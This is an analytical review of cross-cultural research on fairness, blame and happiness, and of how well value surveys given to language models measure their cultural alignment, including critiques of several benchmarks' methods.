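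In *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, with 564 pairs of players and stakes worth at least a day's wages. Mean offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake, compared with 40% to 50% in industrial societies, and responders' behavior varied even more.

| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused |
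|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The Machiguenga refused only one offer, although more than three-quarters of the offers they received were below 30%. The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. A wish to punish unfairness would not explain why they refused the high offers. In much of Melanesia, accepting a large gift puts a person under an obligation, and the players may have seen the offers as gifts of this kind.

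A generous offer isn't necessarily a fair-minded one, because the proposer may only be afraid of refusal. If $x$ is the share offered, a proposer who cares only about average earnings will choose the $x$ that maximises

$$(1-x)\,\Pr(\text{accept} \mid x)$$

Even a selfish proposer might offer 40% if responders often refuse low offers. If responders always accept 40% but accept 10% only two-thirds of the time, both offers earn the proposer 60% of the money on average. For each society with enough refusals, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues estimated the offer that would earn the most. The actual mean offer was higher in all of these societies, and clearly higher in roughly half. Proposers who didn't know how likely refusal was might still have offered extra to be safe. The dictator game removes this motive, because the recipient can't refuse. In the three societies that played it, the average share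 given away ranged from 20% to 32%, and hardly anyone gave nothing.

People in every society therefore showed some concern for other people's share, but in quite different amounts. Offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more and where they gained more from cooperating in daily life. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what individuals did. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan report a later round of studies in which a sample of American adults gave more in the dictator game than people in any of the other societies, nearly double what the Hadza and Tsimane gave. They suggest that the games measure norms for dealing with money and strangers, and that these norms spread with markets and large populations.

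*Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* (Baumard and Sperber, 2010) suggests that players in economic games may differ mainly in how they interpret the situation. A Tsimane farmer might see an anonymous offer as a windfall that the other player happens to control, while an American might see it as joint property. The two could still agree completely about how to divide joint property. If so, the games reveal little about whether people share a concept of fairness, since they cover a situation that some players seldom face. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) similarly suggests that hunter-gatherers' egalitarian sharing may not be so different from sharing within an American household.

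### Children dividing what they earned

Players have less to interpret when the experiment fixes who earned what. *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) did this with 155 children aged four to eleven from three communities. The children came from a German suburb, a Samburu community in Kenya whose elders hold most of the wealth and make most of the decisions, and a Hai||om community in Namibia that values equality and lives partly by gathering food.

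Two children who knew each other fished for magnetic cubes, each in a separate tank. In the main condition, the experimenter rigged the tanks so that one child caught nine cubes and the other three. She put twelve treats in a tube between them, one for each cube, told them to put the treats in their cups, and left the room. In a second condition, both children caught six cubes. In a third, the experimenter fished out the cubes herself and gave nine to one child and three to the other.

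| | Germany | Namibia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median treats (of 12) for a child who caught nine cubes | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Pairs who split evenly after equal catches | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Most common split when nobody had earned the cubes | Even | Even | Even |

The German children divided the treats according to how much each child had caught. The Hai||om children split them almost evenly, giving slightly more to the child who had caught more. Among the Samburu, catching more made no difference to a child's share, and the splits ranged from exactly even to one child taking everything.

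Schäfer and colleagues conclude that dividing rewards by merit is a cultural norm rather than an intuition all humans share. The German and Hai||om results support this well. The Samburu results are harder to interpret, because children whose elders decide how things are divided may have little practice at doing it themselves. The uneven splits might then show only who reached for the tube first. Nobody asked the children what would have been fair. Counting may matter too. Jara-Ettinger, Kidd and colleagues (2015) found in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks* that children in the Amazon moved away from equal sharing in such tasks when they learned to count.

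None of the communities systematically favoured the child with more cubes when neither child had worked for the cubes, and Schäfer and colleagues doubt that any culture would reward laziness over hard work. The communities differed in how far a real difference in work justified departing from equality.

Adults' questionnaire answers divide along the same line. Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, and its original questionnaire treated fairness as one of them. When Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised the questionnaire in 2023 with data from 25 populations, they split fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they deserve). A person can score high on one and low on the other, so two people who both call fairness extremely important may want opposite things. A survey that uses only the word "fairness"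 will record them as agreeing.

### Harm and blame

Even when an act is as clearly harmful as poisoning a village's drinking water, people disagree about how much it matters whether the person meant to do it.

For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and the other two in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. In the stories, somebody hit another person, poisoned a well, took someone's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive. In others the person acted by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for their own, or had a reason not to do it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

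Across all the societies, intent multiplied by five the odds of a judgment one step harsher. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and too small to detect overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa and among the Himba of Namibia. Intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

In a second set of stories, a man hits someone and has an excuse. People in virtually every society, including Yasawa, judged the act much less bad if he did it in self-defence or out of necessity (hitting someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire). Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles but did not count as excuses on Yasawa. No society judged the man less harshly for sincerely believing it was right to hit weak people to toughen them up.

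Barrett and Saxe argue against using these results to rank societies by how much they care about intentions, because every society considers intentions in some contexts and ignores them in others. In parts of Madagascar, people believe that incest brings crop failure and death even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people understand the role of intention well, even in the case of incest. If someone kills a neighbour's chicken by accident, an apology and a replacement are enough, but a deliberate killing leads to a village assembly. Americans also ignore intentions in some cases. A driver can't escape a speeding ticket by explaining that they sped by accident, and someone whose pet tiger injures a visitor is liable however careful they were.

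Some apparent differences between societies may also come from different beliefs about the facts. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may regard putting anything into a well as reckless. Such people could then judge someone who did so more harshly than people in Los Angeles would, even if both groups applied the same rule about carelessness.

Barrett and Saxe also rely on the original study's statistics, but this part of their argument is weaker. The weight people gave to intent varied about as much between societies as between kinds of act (the estimated variances were 0.26 and 0.25), which suggests that culture and context matter by similar amounts. They also cite a third estimate, about twice as large, but it measures how harshly each society judged each act regardless of intent, so it doesn't show that context matters more than culture in how people weigh intent.

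In the same model, the variance in overall harshness was 1.05 between societies and 0.81 between individuals in the same society. Knowing only that a person was Himba would therefore help someone predict how severely that person judges wrongdoing, but the prediction would still often be wrong.

These ratings are all about blame. On average, listeners thought the poisoning victims were worse off than the theft victims, and even more so than anyone affected by the broken food taboo. Nothing in the study suggests that people on Yasawa had an unusual idea of harm. If people agree more about what is harmful than about who is to blame for it, this would fit Gert's view that harm and benefit are more basic notions than moral wrongness.

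Offensive speech is a harm that leaves no visible injury, and people disagree about which speech causes it. For the D3CODE dataset, Aida Davani and colleagues (2024) asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to rate sentences for offensiveness. The ratings differed substantially between regions, and the raters' moral values helped explain the differences. Developers commonly use such labels to train filters, so a filter trained on one region's ratings would apply that region's standard of offence wherever it was used.

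### How happy should a person want to be?

Psychologists usually measure wellbeing by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. A higher score counts as better, up to the top of the scale. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, tested whether people agree. They combined two sets of surveys in which almost 20,000 people in 66 countries rated how strongly an ideal or perfect person would agree with statements expressing satisfaction with life.

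In the larger set, with about 13,000 people in 49 countries, 97% put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but did not want to be happier. In Germany, 86% thought the ideal person would be at least "very happy". In Japan, Ghana, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bhutan, at least 70% set the ideal lower.

The ideal level of satisfaction rose with every measure of how WEIRD a country is, including wealth, schooling and individualism. Its correlation with a combined index was 0.56, and 0.51 after controlling for actual satisfaction in each country. Latin Americans, for example, were about as satisfied as north-western Europeans but had lower ideals. Krys and colleagues propose that the ideal of maximum happiness arose in north-western Europe because the Gulf Stream gave it a mild climate with relatively little disease.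 This explanation is much more speculative than the survey result, because a correlation across countries can't separate the effect of climate from that of everything else in Europe's history.

The difference is easy to exaggerate. The mean ideal was 7.45 out of 9 in north-western Europe and 6.51 elsewhere, a gap of slightly less than one point. The paper describes this gap as 1.93 standard deviations, but those are standard deviations of country averages, which vary far less than individual answers. Up to three in ten Japanese respondents shared the majority German view, so a model that assumed every Japanese user wanted only moderate happiness would often be wrong.

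Psychologists usually equate wellbeing with happiness, and on that view the result means that some societies want less wellbeing. Krys and colleagues prefer to treat wellbeing as a person's sense of living a good life, with happiness as one component alongside others such as meaning, harmony and spirituality. On their view, societies differ in how much each component counts. In Japan, feeling very happy can come with a fear of troubling other people, and being satisfied can conflict with the duty to keep improving. Someone with these concerns might give the ideal person a lower score for satisfaction and still think that person's life was going extremely well.

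Their view resembles the weighted concepts in the example of the two lives, where people care about the same features but give them different weight. It is the more plausible of the two views, but the survey can't establish it because its questions were only about satisfaction. To show that people trade happiness for harmony, researchers would have to ask how much happiness and how much harmony the ideal person has.

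### When survey scores can be compared

All such comparisons assume that a score of 7 means the same thing in Reykjavik and Accra. Measurement invariance is the condition that makes this true. Suppose a questionnaire has several items about satisfaction. The answer that person $p$ in country $g$ gives to item $i$ is

$$x_{ip} = \tau_i^{(g)} + \lambda_i^{(g)}\,\eta_p + \varepsilon_{ip}$$

Here $\eta_p$ is how satisfied the person really is, $\lambda_i^{(g)}$ is how much the answer rises with satisfaction, $\tau_i^{(g)}$ is the baseline answer to that item in that country, and $\varepsilon_{ip}$ is noise.

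Researchers check for invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items belong together in every country. Metric invariance means that each $\lambda_i$ is also equal across countries, so that one can compare relationships, such as how strongly satisfaction goes with income. Scalar invariance means that each $\tau_i$ is equal as well. Only then is it safe to compare averages, because with equal $\lambda_i$ the difference between two countries on an item is

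$$\bar{x}_i^{A} - \bar{x}_i^{B} = \left(\tau_i^{A} - \tau_i^{B}\right) + \lambda_i\left(\bar{\eta}^{A} - \bar{\eta}^{B}\right)$$

People in countries A and B might be equally satisfied, but boasting about one's achievements might be bad manners in B. Answers to an item about getting what one wants from life might then be half a point lower in B, although the second term is zero. If the other items show no gap, a test of scalar invariance will detect the problem.

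However, the test can't detect modesty that lowers the answers to every item in proportion to the item's $\lambda_i$, because the data will look exactly as they would if people in B were less satisfied. To tell these apart, researchers need information beyond the answers themselves, such as how people in each country use rating scales in general. Krys and colleagues considered one such bias, the habit of choosing extreme answers. It is less common in WEIRD countries, so it would tend to raise the ideals reported in other countries and hide part of the gap they found.

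Invariance tests also can't show what a questionnaire leaves out. A set of items about personal satisfaction could pass in every country even if half of the countries cared more about harmony. *Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by using two scales in 63 countries. The American scale treats happiness as an individual's feeling, while the Japanese scale includes harmony and connection with other people. The American idea of happiness was more coherent in more WEIRD countries. Low scores in less WEIRD countries might therefore mean that the questions don't fit together for the people answering them, rather than that those people are unhappy.

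The same problems arise when researchers give these questionnaires to language models. In addition, nobody knows what $\eta$ would be for a model.

### What the words reveal

Besides collecting ratings, researchers can study what people mean by looking at their vocabulary. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that the English word "fair" has no exact equivalent in other languages, even European ones. German speakers, for instance, borrowed the English word. On this view, English speakers who treat fairness as a universal value are mistaking a concept from their own culture for one that all people share.

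The claim about the word may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the study of sharing, the children divided their treats without anyone using a word for "fair". The German children were the strictest about matching rewards to work, even though German had to borrow its word for "fair". A missing word does show that translation is unreliable. If a survey uses "fairness" in English and a word closer to "justice" in another language, respondents are answering different questions.

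In 2020, Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which each word appears, to check whether a word and its translation have similar neighbours. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship matched best, while words for common actions, artefacts and natural kinds matched much less well. The match was better between languages whose speakers live near each other or have similar cultures. Since even words like "bird" don't match perfectly across languages, there is little reason to expect that words for "wellbeing" do.

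Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared emotional meaning in English, Polish and French. They used words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how stirring) and, in English and Polish, dominance (how much in control the word makes one feel). For each language, they found the direction in embedding space along which each rating rises, then measured the cosine similarity between the directions in different languages. These directions are similar to the concept directions that researchers find inside models.

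| Pair | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | No French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | No French ratings |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared, while arousal and dominance differ in more interpretable ways. Between English and Polish, valence is clearly shared more than arousal and dominance. In the two pairs that include French, valence is shared no more than arousal in one and only slightly more in the other, though the French list had only about a thousand words, compared with nearly fourteen thousand in English.

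For arousal, the Polish direction leaned towards words for killing and hospitalisation, and the English one towards sightseeing and bright colours. For dominance, the Polish direction leaned towards monarchs and warlords, and the English one towards kitchens, meals and beds. Some of these differences probably reflect the texts used to train the embeddings rather than the speakers, a problem Sikora and colleagues warn about for several groups of words. The method may also overstate the agreement, because it uses embeddings that other researchers had already aligned by pulling translated words close together, and it was applied to only three languages, all European. Still, the results suggest that speakers can largely agree about which words are pleasant, but agree less about what makes a word exciting or powerful.

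### Agreement across sixty societies

The best evidence for moral universals comes from a study of what societies approve of. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. They found 962 cases in which an ethnographer had noted whether people considered such behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly as a show of strength.

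This agreement is impressive, although the accounts came from outside observers, who may have noticed the virtues they already recognised. People in different societies also agree on some of the circumstances that make a wrong less serious. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to judge a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved it. People in very different places therefore seem to share a rule that can lead them to judge the same act differently, depending on where they live.

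This agreement, like the common minimum of different value systems, doesn't settle what to do when two things people approve of conflict. For example, an official with one job to fill, whose capable nephew has applied, must choose between helping family and treating the applicants equally. The ultimatum games, the children's treats and the ideals of happiness all involved such choices, and societies differed most on them. A test of whether a model shares people's values therefore has to include these conflicts and compare the model's choices with the full range of answers that people in each society give.

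## What do models' answers to value surveys show?

The easiest way to compare a language model with people is to give it a questionnaire that people have already answered. Researchers often use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has collected answers from large representative samples in 120 countries and territories. They tell the model to reply with only a number or an option, ask each question in several wordings, and compare the model's average reply with each country's average.

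### From ten answers to a point on a map

Many studies plot the result on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which has two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise wellbeing and tolerance. The other runs from traditional to secular values. *Inglehart’s values* lists the questions behind the second axis, which include how important God is in a person's life, whether abortion can be justified, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

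The map condenses ten answers into two numbers. Let $z_q$ be a country's average answer to question $q$, after subtracting the average over all countries and dividing by the standard deviation. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weights $w_q$ for which the sum

$$PC_1 = \sum_{q=1}^{10} w_q\, z_q$$

varies most from country to country, then finds a second sum, $PC_2$, that is uncorrelated with the first. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, give the rescaling that turns these into map coordinates, $x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$. A model's ten answers go through the same formulas. Since two numbers can't preserve ten, a model can land next to a country while answering several of the questions quite differently from the people who live there.

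*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, later updated) placed five versions of OpenAI's GPT on a map of cultural values with 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model to answer as an average human being. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

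*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with far more questions, compared GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 survey variables. It measured GPT's resemblance to each nation by correlating GPT's average answers with the national averages. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, resemblance fell as that distance grew. The correlation was -0.70, so distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance. National wealth predicted resemblance even better, with a correlation of 0.85, and these data can't separate the effect of being Western from the effect of being rich.

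Atari and colleagues also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly chose personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles. This list is closer to a stereotype than the survey answers are, because GPT was describing people in general and gave them features typical of a minority.

A Western lean fits all three hypotheses about what a model has learned, because the additions to a shared core could be Western, and a culture-indexed model could default to Western values when nobody names a country. Telling the hypotheses apart requires varying the culture and seeing what the model does.

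### Advice for ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did this with requests for advice instead of survey questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received ten dilemmas. In one, a husband expects his wife to give up her career, and in another, close to the shopkeeper's situation, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents who need support. For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, they received only a plain English version. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the scores a benchmark computed from each country's WVS answers.

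The replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. The table averages the published scores for each country.

| Country | Score of the advice | Survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
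| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | -0.4 |

Japan was the only country where the advice was more traditional than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata argues that this is because the models learned an old picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, which no longer matches recent Japanese survey answers.

If this is right, it is more direct evidence of stereotyping than the Western lean is. A model that gave everyone the same advice could be too individualist for Nigeria without stereotyping Nigerians. The models' advice to Americans scored 4.2, so giving Japanese users the same advice would have put them almost exactly on the Japanese benchmark. They missed it because they made the advice more traditional for Japanese users, applying a stereotype that Japanese people on average don't fit.

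The benchmark is unreliable. The audit uses question 45 of the survey to measure attitudes to divorce, question 71 for authority and question 75 for gender roles. In the published data files, question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be good (World Values Survey, 2023), question 71 is about confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2024), and question 75 is about confidence in universities (World Values Survey, German file, 2023). Six of the ten dilemmas depend on these three questions. The error seems unlikely to be only in the question numbers, because the audit's divorce benchmark makes Americans less accepting of divorce than Indians. The audit's largest gap, for the wife's career, may therefore be between the models' advice and people's trust in universities.

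Japan's benchmark is also at the maximum of 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so the models could only match it or fall below it. Jeripity Venkata repeated the analysis without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, and the Japanese gap remained, but that analysis still included two of the four dilemmas at the maximum. The audit describes a score of 5.00 as a national average at the end of the answer scale, which would require every respondent to give the same extreme answer. More probably, the calculation stretched the scale so that the most extreme country was at the end. In that case, a 4 for Japan and a 4 for a piece of advice don't mean the same thing. Mexican and Japanese users received advice with the same average score, which was rated too individualist for Mexican users and too traditional for Japanese users only because their countries' benchmarks differ.

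A comparison that doesn't use the benchmark is more convincing. When a dilemma was already in the local language, adding the user's country made the advice more collectivist for seven of the nine countries. The score fell from 3.90 to 3.63 for Japan, from 3.95 to 3.50 for China and from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico. It rose for Brazil and, slightly, for Germany. The scoring models had information about the country in both cases, so that information can't explain the shift. The three models therefore have some concept of what people from a country want and adjust their advice to it. The audit can't establish whether that concept is accurate or outdated.

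### Small changes to the questions

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind value surveys on five leading models of the time. The assumptions were that a model's answers stay stable when details unrelated to values change, that its agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can make it answer as a member of a given culture would.

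To test stability, Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to the models, reversed the order of the answer options, and varied whether the models replied with a number or with the words of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. The models also compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more individualist or more collectivist, for example. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters shifted some of their preferences more than any other change did. People's answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions, but the researchers did not measure how much people's answers would shift on the same tests.

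Khan and colleagues tested whether agreement on one issue carries over to another. They grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and long-term orientation, and then by only some of the six. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping hardly better than chance. This was also true of the human data, so it's a problem for anyone who judges a culture by one or two traits. The result for models is harder to interpret because each of the five models answered for a different set of 13 countries, which mixes differences between countries with differences between models.

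The studies seem to disagree about steering. Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country brought its answers closer to people's real answers for 71% of countries. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. An exaggerated picture of Finns would explain the rise, though the distance alone doesn't indicate which way the answers moved.

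Khan and colleagues found that even with prompts optimised on real answers, models were about twice as far from the human populations as those populations were from each other. This comparison is probably too harsh, because a country's average evens out the extremes in individual answers, so a single citizen would also be far from their country's average.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When GPT-4o had to state a preference for saving people in one of two countries, it favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that the inequality came largely from the format. But the neutral answer could also come from the format, since "no preference" is the obvious choice when it's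 available. A system that has to divide a medical budget between regions can't answer "no preference", so the forced answer may be more informative for that purpose.

### Noise and signal

Khan and colleagues show that answers move, but not whether a particular answer is steady enough to use. Nguyen and Ahmad proposed a ratio for this. They gave the ten questions behind the map to 12 models, from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

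$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs in which only the random sampling changes. $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions, which combine ten wordings with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between the models' average answers.

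Models refused to answer in three of the 120 pairs of model and question, so those pairs had no ratio. Of the other 117 ratios, 49 were above 1, including 14 above 2. The worst was 5.56. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is more than the distance between GPT-4o and Uruguay on Tao and colleagues' map. It moved Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, by at most 0.11.

Despite its name, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ measures the spread between models, not between countries, so a model can fail even when its noise is small compared with the differences between countries. Suppose a model's answers about abortion, on a scale from 1 to 10, vary by 0.3 between runs and 0.9 between prompts, while the 12 models' averages have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is 1.2, so the model fails. If national averages have a standard deviation of 2, the same noise is 0.6 of the spread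 between countries, and the model's answers could still show that it is closer to Sweden than to Jordan. If all models leaned toward Western answers to the same degree, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ would be close to zero and almost every ratio would be huge, even though the lean was obvious.

Adding the two kinds of noise is also cautious. If they are independent, the combined noise in this example is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.95$, and the model passes. Averaging over wordings would reduce the noise further, but it would not remove the effect of tone if every wording had the same tone.

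So the count of 49 means that one often can't tell from a single answer how a model differs from other models, but those 42% of answers may still be useful for comparing models with countries. The Western lean still appeared in the test. Two models refused too many questions for Nguyen and Ahmad to place them on the map, and the other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all landed in the self-expressive half. Nguyen and Ahmad see this as a reason to doubt that the training data explain the lean, and suggest that the survey procedure is at least partly responsible. But they asked every question in English, so the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

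The refusals affected some of the questions that matter most for comparing cultures. Llama 3.1 8B never answered the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, never answered the one about national pride. A low ratio doesn't prove that an answer is meaningful. GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of 0.00 because it usually gave the same answer whatever the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that such answers are reliable but may have nothing to do with culture.

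### Answers that go together

In surveys, people who want religion to have a larger role in society also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested whether models' answers are correlated in the same way. He asked four small models 143 WVS questions, treated each run of the questionnaire as one respondent, and computed the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions.

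A model can reproduce a country's average opinions without reproducing how those opinions correlate among its people. When Mistral-7B reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, its averages were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries. But on Libovický's measure of how much the correlations between answers differ, Mistral differed from Americans by 1.62, while no two human populations, even Americans and Iranians, differed by more than 0.95. Mistral's answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

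Mistral's average answers also depended on how it chose each token. When it always chose the most likely next token, with the same reasoning prompt, the squared difference from American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188, which is more than the difference between the United States and Iran. Anyone who had run only one version would have concluded either that Mistral's answers were close to American ones or that they were very different.

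Some of the connections between models' answers may have nothing to do with values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models with human samples on 29 psychological questionnaires. These questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I like meeting people" and "I avoid meeting people". Correlations between agreement with the two kinds of statement were between -0.69 and -0.82 among humans but between +0.61 and +0.81 among models, so models that agreed more with a statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. Habits of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' responses and 9% to 16% in people's. In the measurement equation for human surveys, models would differ mainly in the baseline $\tau$ and very little in the trait $\eta$ that the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

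### Rankings that hold while scores move

Didenko and colleagues tried to build a more robust test, GYROval, by replacing survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half contrast obedience with emancipation, and the other half contrast sacred with secular values. The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and four roles for the model: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, or judging what someone else did. A model's score is the share of its choices that are emancipative or secular.

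Didenko and colleagues checked whether the ranking of 20 models stayed the same when conditions changed. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, barely affected it. For 11 models that also took the test in Russian, the English and Russian rankings correlated at 0.90 for emancipation and 0.79 for secular values. Across roles, the average correlation was lower, at 0.65 for emancipation and 0.35 for secular values. Because each role has its own scenarios, even a perfectly stable ranking would have reached only about 0.80 and 0.56. The top of the ranking was steady, but one model in the middle moved between 4th and 19th place on emancipation.

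The scores themselves changed much more. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone's behaviour, 67% when advising and 57% when acting as an agent. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of this drop. Still, it would be risky to use a model's opinion of how the shopkeeper has lived to predict how it will manage his week.

GYROval has no human answers to compare with, so it can rank models but can't show that any of them is more Western than Nigerians or Finns. The order of the answer options could also make the ranking look more stable than it should. Didenko and colleagues' automatic check could identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 scenarios, and that option was listed second in 129 of them. They kept the order fixed in the main test because a pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the pilot's details are missing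 from their records. A model that consistently preferred the second option would look emancipative in every role, theme and language.

### From an answer to a concept

Different value concepts can produce the same survey answer. Two models could both rate divorce as justifiable, one on the grounds of personal choice and the other on the grounds that children suffer in unhappy homes. They would give different advice to a couple whose children are happy. GPT-4o's answers closely match Jordan's when it is prompted to answer as a Jordanian, which shows that it has information about Jordanian opinion, but it might never use that information when a Jordanian asks for help with a family quarrel.

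There is some evidence that the values models express in survey answers differ from those they express in other responses. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a 2026 study that gave models both a values questionnaire and everyday situations to complete in their own words. Over 14 cases, the median rank correlation between the same model's two value profiles was 0.04. That is practically no relationship, although the result is very uncertain with so few cases.

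Surveys are more useful for ruling out explanations. The Western lean recurs across developers, wordings and questionnaires, so models are unlikely to be culturally neutral by default. Models also change their advice when a user names a country, so they must have learned more about values than a bundle of Western associations. They could still judge by those associations alone and use stereotypes about other nationalities to adjust their answers. The culture-indexed hypothesis predicts the same changes in advice, so telling the two hypotheses apart would require testing models on unfamiliar cases that no stereotype covers.

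Examining a model's internals doesn't correct for faulty test items. Didenko and colleagues also built concept directions in four smaller models by contrasting the GYROval scenarios where a model chose one option with those where it chose the other. Writing these directions into the models reversed between 50% and 100% of their choices. The directions may represent "choose the second option" rather than a value, because the emancipative or secular option nearly always came second. Swapping the options in half of the scenarios would distinguish between these explanations.

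## What are a model's representations of moral values made of?

A direction built to represent a value may represent something else, such as the position of an answer in a list. Decomposing the direction into its components can help show what it represents. If the bundle hypothesis is right, a direction for fairness should consist almost entirely of associations typical of one culture.

### Reading culture from word vectors

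Researchers first looked for cultural associations in word embeddings. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured whether a word's vector was closer to the vectors of pleasant words or unpleasant ones. Words for flowers were closer to the pleasant words than words for insects were, and names common among white Americans were closer than names common among Black Americans. Both preferences have exactly the same form in the embedding, even though most people anywhere would probably share the preference for flowers, while the preference among names comes from the history of particular societies.

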